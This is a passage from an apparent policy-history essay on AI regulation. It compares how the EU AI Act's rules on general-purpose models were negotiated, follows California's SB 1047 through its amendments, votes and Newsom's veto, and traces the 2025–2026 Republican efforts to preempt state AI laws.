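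The final trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules on models within its first 22 hours, and the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December. They kept the two tiers that France, Germany and Italy had opposed and lowered the compute threshold from Spain's 10^26 to 10^25. When the Act passed in 2024, GPT-4 was already above 10^25, but no known model had crossed 10^26. The number of business users is no longer one of the tests in the European Commission's *Article 51*, though the Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold.

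In other respects the final deal was narrower than Spain's draft. Only developers of models with systemic risk must carry out model evaluations, and open-source models are exempt from many duties unless they pose systemic risk.

The table compares the main positions with the Act as adopted.

| Dimension | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
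|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | General-purpose systems that may be used in high-risk ones | All foundation models, including open-source ones | All foundation models | Basic duties for most general-purpose models; extra duties for those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Duty | Some high-risk requirements, to be specified by the Commission | Reduce risks, test, document, manage quality and register | Provide a model card under a code of conduct | Basic: document the model, respect copyright, summarise training data. Extra: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model |
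| Timing | After an implementing act | Before a model goes on the market | Codes first; sanctions only after an observation period | From 2 August 2025, a year before most of the Act |
| Penalty | The Act's general fines | The Act's general fines | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Effect on other laws | Existing EU law stays in force | Existing EU law stays in force | Existing EU law stays in force | Existing EU law stays in force |

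The final Act is weaker than Parliament's version on coverage, because it drops the requirement for most developers to test their models and reduce the risks. For the developers who still have these duties, it removes registration and quality management but adds incident reporting, which Article 28b lacked. The Act is much stronger than the three-government paper on duties and penalties. The paper covered more models but required only a model card for them.

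### Did lobbying gut the rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". It says the negotiators deleted most of Parliament's proposed binding obligations and left only transparency rules for all but the largest models. It adds that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in March 2024. Both companies were content with the result. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that a lot of work had led to significant improvements at the end.

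In its coverage of the deal, Agence Europe concluded instead that Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed, and that the codes the three governments wanted would supplement binding rules, not replace them. Science|Business (2023) likewise reported that the deal kept extra checks on the most capable models despite French and German lobbying.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare the Act with. Campaigners compare it with Article 28b, and by that standard most developers escaped most of the duties. News reports compare it with the demands of France, Germany and Italy three weeks earlier, which the negotiators mostly refused. The Commission's 2021 proposal had nothing on models, so any binding rule was a gain over it.

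The order of events also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Parliament had given up the high-risk label by June, before most of Aleph Alpha's meetings with ministers. Spain and Parliament were already working on tiers, which the three governments later opposed, so those governments cannot be solely responsible for the narrower coverage. Their influence is easier to see in the Commission's compromise after the November walkout. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described that text as keeping the tiers but weakening the regulation overall. The governments' resistance may also have made codes of practice more important, since Parliament accepted a code in exchange for keeping binding duties.

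Microsoft had asked governments to remove references to independent experts from Parliament's text, and the US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act does not require independent auditors to oversee developers' internal tests. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained about this when the deal was announced. Microsoft seems to have got what it wanted, but a developer could probably have complied with Parliament's text without using independent experts, because Article 28b listed evaluation with them only as an example of an appropriate method, after the words "such as".

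There is little academic work on the question. Wang (2025) traced the negotiations through position papers, meeting records and successive drafts in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*. Wang concluded that large multinationals had failed to influence lawmakers before June 2023, and that smaller European companies then succeeded because they had better access to their own governments and seemed more credible. This is an undergraduate thesis that relies partly on the same kinds of lobbying records as the campaign groups, so it adds only modest support. The pattern is believable, though, because a European government could defend Mistral as a matter of national interest much more easily than it could defend Google.

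On this evidence, lobbying probably helped to narrow the rules and move detail out of the law, but it did not prevent binding duties on the most capable models. The low threshold also matters more over time than the campaigners' point about GPT-4 suggests, because the 2026 amendments to the Act left it at 10^25, and a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation.

### The vote in March 2024

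Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. It had adopted its own position nine months earlier by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The table's counts of members voting in favour, against and abstaining come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Left's votes against and abstentions are the European Parliament's totals minus the other groups' figures.

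| Political group | June 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 131–6–11 | 153–1–4 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 126–2–1 | 129–0–1 |
| Renew (liberal) | 85–1–7 | 80–2–7 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 65–0–1 | 58–6–0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 37–8–16 | 38–8–13 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 17–3–29 | 41–1–11 |
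| The Left | 14–2–20 | 4–21–4 |
| Members without a group | 24–6–8 | 20–7–9 |

The three largest groups supported both versions almost unanimously. Voss's objections in early 2023 therefore had not become the position of his group, the European People's Party, and only one of its members voted against the final text. Support grew most in Identity and Democracy, while the Left went from mostly abstaining to mostly opposing.

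The vote was on the whole law, so the shift does not by itself show that the negotiators had weakened the Act to please the right. In the second half of the trilogue, governments had won exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition by police, a ban Parliament had treated as a priority. Those exceptions may explain the Left's change better than the rules on models do. Opposition on the right was also sometimes unrelated to the content of the rules. Markus Buchheit of Alternative für Deutschland, a German far-right party, said his party supported regulating AI in principle but wanted each country to do it separately, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024).

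Renew publicly congratulated Tudorache on the result. Renew Europe (2024) presented the Act as the group's own work on fundamental rights and democracy, and did not mention the French government's attempt to remove binding rules on models. Because few voters follow trilogue negotiations, a group can claim credit for such a law even when one of its largest national parties tried to weaken it.

### The code of practice

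The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves much of the detail about which risks to assess, and how thoroughly, to a code of practice. The code would fill the gap until European standards bodies wrote technical standards, which was expected to take up to three years. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

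The Commission ran the process of writing the code, which had nearly 1,000 participants. Party groups had been able to amend Article 28b and vote on it, but they had no vote on the code. They therefore could not decide the list of risks that developers must examine, which accounts for much of how demanding the law is.

Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, followed the code through its four versions for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They consulted experts from the Future of Life Institute and Pour Demain, which both advocate stronger AI safety rules. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The second, a month later, split the list into risks that developers would have to deal with, such as nuclear weapons and loss of human oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to infrastructure,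 public security and fundamental rights. Critics objected that the Act made no such distinction and that the draft treated large-scale discrimination as optional. The third draft, in March 2025, kept the split and gave the optional group the more tentative name "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

The ranking clearly weakened the code's protection of fundamental rights. Its effect on AI safety was less clear. Loss of control and some risks of mass-casualty weapons stayed in the compulsory group, but risks to infrastructure became optional, even though an attack on a power grid could also kill many people.

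The final code, published on 10 July 2025, dropped the two-tier list. Developers that sign it must analyse whether other risks, such as major accidents and harm to mental health, are systemic in their case. The code also removed whistleblower protections and the adequacy assessments that earlier drafts had required of developers. But it still generally requires outsiders to assess new models with systemic risk, unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies. The code thus restored an independent check that the Act itself does not require, though only for companies that sign.

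Torchio and Goodger mainly criticize the timing of risk reports. Developers need to send the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks only when they release it, so regulators may learn of a dangerous capability too late to prevent harm, and models that a company uses internally largely escape scrutiny. The AI Office also promised a one-year grace period to companies that signed the code. By September 2025, most Western developers had supported the code or said they would, and Meta was the only one of the largest companies to refuse.

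## California's SB 1047 and the split among Democrats, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on 7 February 2024. Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, so Republicans could not block the bill. Both chambers passed it, but Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it on 29 September. By then, several of California's best-known Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed it.

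Three outside groups formally sponsored SB 1047, as California allows. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group, campaign on the risks of AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive group that wants more people to share in AI's benefits. It contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. The blog's account comes from anonymous people on the same side, so it is better evidence of how the bill's backers worked than of why their opponents acted.

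### The original bill

The bill began as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). This version had no cost threshold and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks.

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That meant the ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included $500 million of damage from a model committing crimes on its own. A developer that could rule all this out had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and most of the other duties then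 fell away. Otherwise it had to:

- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy in its possession;
- write and follow a safety protocol that named specific tests;
- test the model again after training;
- refrain from training or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of such a disaster remained;
- certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

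A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would review the certificates, write safety standards, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general on violations. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages or order a developer to shut a model down.

SB 1047 would have let each developer judge whether its model was safe enough to release, without a state license, and the attorney general could have sued developers that judged badly. But the bill went further than a transparency law, because a developer that published an honest safety plan and followed it would still have broken the law if it released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

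By June, the bill covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. According to Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), 10^26 operations cost more than that in February, so the cost threshold excluded almost nobody at first. It would exclude more developers as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halved, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost $75 million, and the bill would not cover it.

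The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tightened the bill in other ways. It removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe in advance and required outside audits from 2028, according to its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### The August amendments

On 7 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on its "suspense file", where bills that would cost the state money wait for a decision. That month Wiener told KQED he wasn't interested in passing a symbolic bill and would refuse amendments that made SB 1047 weak. On 15 August the committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 3, with a long list of amendments from Wiener.

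In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, gives a reason for each change. He presents many of the changes as clarifications, but the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), shows that several of them altered what developers had to do or what they risked. Calvin credits broad groups, such as industry and open-source developers, and doesn't name companies. But Anthropic had requested several of the changes in a public letter to Wiener in July, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division, fines before any harm had occurred, and rules on pricing.

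Calvin says the oversight division was cut from the bill because stakeholders worried about excessive overhead. Cutting it probably also made the bill cheaper, as Pluribus News reported, at a time when California had a large budget deficit. The existing Government Operations Agency would take over three of its tasks: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, which grew from five members to nine, would approve the agency's rules. Developers would send their compliance statements and incident reports to the attorney general, who would no longer have a specialist division to help interpret them.

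Under the June text, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, but could get an injunction or a shutdown order only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The August amendments roughly reversed this, allowing injunctions for any violation but fines on developers for unsafe conduct only after harm or an imminent threat. Calvin attributes the limit on fines to concerns about premature enforcement. The wider access to injunctions was of limited value because California courts grant them only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

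Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power and $50 million on data but never writes a safety protocol, and nobody gets hurt. Under the June version, the developer could have been fined $25 million. Under the final text, there would be no fine, and the attorney general could only ask a court to order the developer to comply. If the failure led to an attack, the fine could reach $20 million, plus damages. This maximum is lower than in June because the amendments based the fine on the cost of computing power instead of the cost of development.

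The original bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The amended bill required them to take "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in their position. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the developer's precautions compared with those of its competitors. Calvin explains the change by arguing that nobody can foresee every harm from a model that may behave unexpectedly. Reasonable care is already the usual standard in injury lawsuits, so the amended requirement added less to existing law.

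A company that fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on new data, could become responsible for the result. The amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, mainly to reassure people who adapt open-source models. The bill already had a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $30 million to reach at a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations. The $10 million minimum would therefore matter only if prices fell by two-thirds or the agency lowered the compute threshold.

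Other amendments loosened some requirements and tightened others. Developers could now record their tests before release rather than specify them before training, because testing often changes along the way. Wiener also dropped the perjury penalty and a uniform pricing requirement that both start-ups and larger companies had criticised. But developers now had to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports, and auditors faced binding rules and penalties for lying. The amendments also narrowed an exemption for dangerous information that is already public. It now covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, not what an expert might piece together from obscure papers on viruses.

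The table scores the final text against the June version, so it also includes changes from July and later in August.

| Dimension | June 2024 | Final text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, except that fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | −1 |
| Duty | Reasonable assurance; safety protocol goes to the Division | Reasonable care; redacted protocol and audit reports are public | −1 for care, +1 for publication |
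| Timing | Specific tests set before training; audits from 2028 | Specific tests recorded before release; audits from 2026 | −1 for tests, +1 for audits |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30%, for any violation | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | −1 |
| Effect on other laws | Other laws stay in force | Other laws stay in force | 0 |

The table has no separate row for the loss of the Division, since developers' duties were much the same without it. The loss might still have mattered a great deal in practice, because the reports still needed someone to read them.

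### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Reported totals for the Assembly vote differ because members can add or change their votes after the first count. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* gave 41 to 9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49 to 15.

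The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists names without parties. Matching the names to parties gives this result:

| Assembly, 28 August | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

SB 1047 needed 41 votes in the Assembly, and Democrats held enough seats to pass it alone. Only about a quarter of them withheld their support. Seven voted no, and the rest did not vote.

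Amendments had somewhat weakened the bill by August, yet opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine. The amendments may have prevented greater losses, since the campaign against the bill was also much larger by then. Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. The changes certainly helped with Anthropic, which had said in July that it could not support the bill without them. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", as TechYes reported. The amendments did not secure Newsom's agreement, which the bill also needed.

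### Opposition from Congress

On the day of the August amendments, Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom with Ro Khanna and six other California House Democrats in support of a veto. They argued that the bill concentrated on extreme and hypothetical dangers while doing little about misinformation, discrimination or lost jobs. They also thought the science of testing for the extreme dangers was too immature to write into law, and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-source models. Khanna, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said separately that the bill would punish small businesses and entrepreneurs.

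Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House who represented San Francisco, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. She cited Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed it. Li had warned in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. She had founded an AI company, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

Wiener and his allies had a good answer to some of this. A start-up that spent less than $100 million training a model had no duties as its developer, and the final text required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' voluntary promises into law. Those promises partly answer the complaint about immature science, since the companies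 had already said they would run such tests.

Liability was a more serious problem for open-source developers. Anyone can download and fine-tune an open model, but the original developer would remain responsible unless the fine-tuning was very large. The Assembly privacy committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others could modify. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI's own statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behaviour. The August amendments helped by limiting responsibility to harms that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled, but a court would still have had to decide what counted as reasonable care for a model that anyone could alter.

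The politicians' jobs may explain the split better than party or region does. The bill's opponents in Congress came mostly from the same party and state as its supporters, and Wiener and Pelosi represented the same city. Members of Congress have an obvious reason to prefer federal rules, which they would write. Wiener replied that Congress was not writing any. After the veto he blamed its "continuing paralysis" for leaving the companies without binding restrictions, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

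### Where the companies stood

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Microsoft told KQED that it had no position but would prefer federal legislation. OpenAI also argued for federal rules in a letter to Wiener, and warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener answered that leaving wouldn't help companies, because the bill would apply to any company that did business in the state.

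Three of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, which makes it hard to believe some critics' claim that the bill was a plot by large companies to burden their smaller rivals. Musk supported it even though his own company, xAI, was training large models and would probably have had to comply. He had warned about AI for years, and Astral Codex Ten partly credits his endorsement to Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI on safety.

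### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also rejected one of OpenAI's main objections, that states should leave national security risks to the federal government.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. They applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, he argued. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument about the AI Act ten months earlier.

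Newsom had a point that the bill would have missed dangerous small models. The Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so a $5 million model specialised in designing viruses would have escaped the law. This is a reason to add a second rule for such models, though, and the veto left the large ones uncovered as well. Astral Codex Ten adds that nobody in the debate had been asking for stricter rules on small models. The bill's opponents had demanded assurances that it would exempt them.

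The argument for regulating use is weaker for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Rules on high-risk uses work well for a bank or a hospital, which the state can inspect, but they do little to stop a terrorist who fine-tunes a model to help build a weapon, because the terrorist won't comply. In that case, the developer is the only party that can test the model beforehand and that the state can realistically hold to account. The bill required the developer to assess the model for catastrophic risks. It did not impose new duties on each basic function, and a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions had no duties under the bill.

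Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. That request is sensible but hard to reconcile with acting before a catastrophe, since the clearest evidence of one would come too late to prevent it. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li and other experts would help develop new safeguards.

The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Senate had passed the final version with 30 votes, three more than an override required, but the Assembly had passed it with 48, six too few.

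### Why Newsom vetoed it

Ambition is the explanation with the least evidence. Newsom could not run for governor again, and many people expected him to run for president in 2028. Yet Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. Signing it would probably have been popular, if voters noticed, so if ambition played a part, Newsom was more likely trying to please donors and party leaders than voters. Astral Codex Ten also reports a theory that Pelosi opposed the bill to deny Wiener a success, because he might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Wiener did later run for the seat, so the rivalry was plausible, but the blog calls the theory conspiratorial and cites only unnamed insiders.

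There is more evidence of industry pressure. Astral Codex Ten reports that Ron Conway, an investor worth about $1.5 billion, lobbied against SB 1047, and names Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as other influential opponents from Silicon Valley. Conway had organised technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and given $200,000 to the campaign opposing it. Newsom's choice of Li, a prominent critic of the bill, to help design its replacement is also consistent with industry pressure. These connections show that opponents had access to Newsom, but not that they changed his mind. The bill's supporters also had influence, including Musk and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which matters in California politics.

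The two explanations also overlap. Newsom began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that could benefit the public. A governor who answers for the state's economy could hold that view without any lobbying, much as the French and German ministers did, and would also be easy for lobbyists to persuade.

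Doubt about the policy itself is the explanation for Newsom's veto with the best documentary support, because he gave his reasons in writing and had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month. But his stated objection to choosing models by their size can't have been decisive on its own, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold. He more likely objected to what SB 1047 would have required of those models' developers, and to what they would have had to pay if they didn't comply.

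## Congress and the Republican dispute over blocking state laws, 2023 to March 2026

Wiener defended SB 1047 partly by arguing that Congress was not writing rules for frontier models. Members of both parties had discussed such rules since 2023, but Congress had passed none. In 2025 the debate in Congress shifted from what to require of developers to whether states could impose any requirements on them. The question of state authority divided Republicans, who by then controlled both chambers and the presidency.

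### Two years of bipartisan study

Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who then led the Senate, held nine closed forums on AI in late 2023 with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues. Company executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups took part, and one forum dealt with extreme risks. The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024 but left the writing of bills to the Senate's committees.

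Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, released a short but more specific framework in September 2023. It proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. Developers would have to test models before release and report incidents, and people harmed by AI could sue. The licensing proposal went further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which did not require a licence in any version. Neither party's leaders adopted the framework.

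House leaders of both parties appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which reported on 17 December 2024. Lawfare counts 66 findings and 85 recommendations across 15 sections, and says the report went beyond the Senate roadmap. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024), the members wanted the federal government to adopt AI for its own use and set guardrails to protect Americans and national security.

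No AI safety law followed, partly because of timing. Congress had only a few working days left that year, as NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reported, and unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the task force, said that something needed to be done but that the group's future was unclear. Republicans were about to take full control, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order.

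The breadth of the work probably didn't help either, because its 85 recommendations covered so many subjects that every member could find something to support without voting on duties for frontier developers. No deadline or accident forced party leaders to choose. Research on older issues suggests that such pressure is one of the conditions for parties to take up a proposal.

### The moratorium, version by version

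In 2025, House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that, unlike ordinary preemption, this moratorium would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones. Alvarez wrote for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the clause, but the analysis compares the clause's successive versions in more detail than most news reports do.

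The clause applied to existing laws as well as new ones. It barred states from limiting, restricting or regulating AI but let them keep laws that facilitated it. That distinction would have been hard to apply. A state law that licenses driverless cars, for example, both allows them on the road and restricts who may operate them. Alvarez adds that the definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool, and that private companies could have sued to enforce the ban.

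Republicans used the budget bill because most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and they had only 53 seats. The budget bill could pass with a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, but each provision had to have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to broadband money. The federal government already had a $42.5 billion programme (BEAD) to help states extend internet access, and the bill would have added $500 million.

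| Version | Length | How it would bind a state | Exemptions, apart from laws that facilitate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | Ten years | Directly | Criminal laws |
| Cruz's first Senate text | Ten years | Directly, with a passing reference to broadband money | None for criminal laws |
| Cruz's revised text | Ten years | Through broadband money, though Alvarez argues that it still banned state laws directly | None for criminal laws |
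| Compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn | Five years | Through broadband money | Certain state laws, which Cruz said protected children and artists |
| Budget bill as the Senate passed it | No moratorium | – | – |

A Republican bill had a serious weakness because it did not exempt criminal laws. Alvarez argues that the Senate text could have blocked a Utah law that had recently widened the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to include AI-generated images.

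Accounts also differed on how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states that regulated AI would lose access only to the new $500 million fund, while Alvarez thought the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion at risk. A state that expected $600 million from the existing programme and $7 million from the new fund would lose $7 million by keeping its AI laws under the first reading, and up to $607 million under the second. Senators from rural states had good reason to worry even if the first reading was right, because a court might have chosen the second. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents disliked the risk to internet grants and thought their own states had valuable AI laws.

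Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had objected that the Senate text would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. She then turned against the compromise, saying that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On the evening of 30 June, she and three other senators, Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins, offered an amendment to delete the whole clause. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early the next morning.

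### Why 99–1 does not measure support for AI safety

Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate, was among the 99 senators who voted to delete it, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed Trump's wider budget bill. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, senators who favoured preemption had little to gain from voting for a clause that was going to lose. Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues would have preferred not to vote on the matter, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, which quotes The Hill.

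Alvarez also attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the reconciliation rules, and says it did not show that nearly all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws. The concession is telling because an opponent of the moratorium would have reason to present the vote as a mandate.

The amendment imposed no duties on developers, so even the senators who sincerely wanted to protect state laws were not voting for rules on frontier models. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, and Blackburn spoke of children, artists and conservatives. No state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models until Newsom signed California's SB 53 three months later. The moratorium could have stopped California from enforcing that law, so its defeat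 mattered a great deal for AI safety, but few senators gave that as their reason.

### The defence bill and the executive order

On 17 November 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence bill for a new attempt to block state AI laws. Trump publicly backed the idea the next day. The bill would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate, but few senators would vote against a must-pass bill over one AI clause.

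Preemption failed again, but the defence bill that became law in December did contain provisions on the government's own use of AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). For example, intelligence agencies must track how well their models perform, including on safety. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, later summed up the main objection to the moratorium as "you can't preempt something with nothing" in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

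Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Only Congress can pass a statute that preempts state AI laws, so he used the powers a president does have over lawsuits, grants and federal agencies. The text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump ordered:

- the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court;
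- the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to make the states on it ineligible for some of the remaining BEAD money, as far as the law allowed;
- other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants;
- the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws;
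- two White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws at odds with the administration's policy.

The broadband condition revived a threat that the Senate had voted to remove five months earlier. The disclosure provisions were probably the most important for AI safety, because they threatened transparency laws like SB 53. Trump also told the commerce secretary to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

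The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the law that the advisers were to draft. The exemptions did not restrict the task force's lawsuits. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, promised that the administration would not target state child safety laws, but the order did not include that promise.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Trump's own side. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that "an executive order can't block states" and that Florida would continue to regulate AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the order "entirely unenforceable" in a post he later deleted.

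### The framework of March 2026

The White House published its proposals for Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 20 March 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026) points out that earlier White House documents had set out a general strategy, while this one asked Congress for particular laws. The administration recommended protections for children, households' electricity bills, and people's voices and likenesses. It also recommended that states keep control over zoning, their own use of AI, and general laws against fraud and harm to consumers.

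The administration wanted states to have almost no role in regulating frontier models. It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state borders and affects national security. It also wanted to bar states from penalising a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law. That would rule out much of what SB 1047 tried to do, since the bill was partly about people using a model to build a weapon.

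The administration proposed very little to replace those state rules. Its framework called on Congress to ensure that national security agencies had the technical capacity to understand frontier models and planned for potential concerns, but not to create a new body to regulate AI. The framework would not have required developers to write safety plans, test models or report incidents. Kim and O'Brien (2026), in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, noted that it did not address catastrophic risks such as out-of-control AI agents. Existing federal law placed no such duties on developers, so the framework did not weaken it. But the framework was much weaker than the state laws it would have displaced, since it would have limited what states could require without setting a federal minimum.

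House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the framework. They would also need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat from New Jersey, had already complained that the framework did not hold AI companies accountable.

### What Republicans disagreed about

Cruz and the White House both wanted national rules that required little of developers. In September 2025 Cruz had also proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask for federal rules that hindered them to be suspended. Preemption was thus part of his broader effort to reduce regulation.

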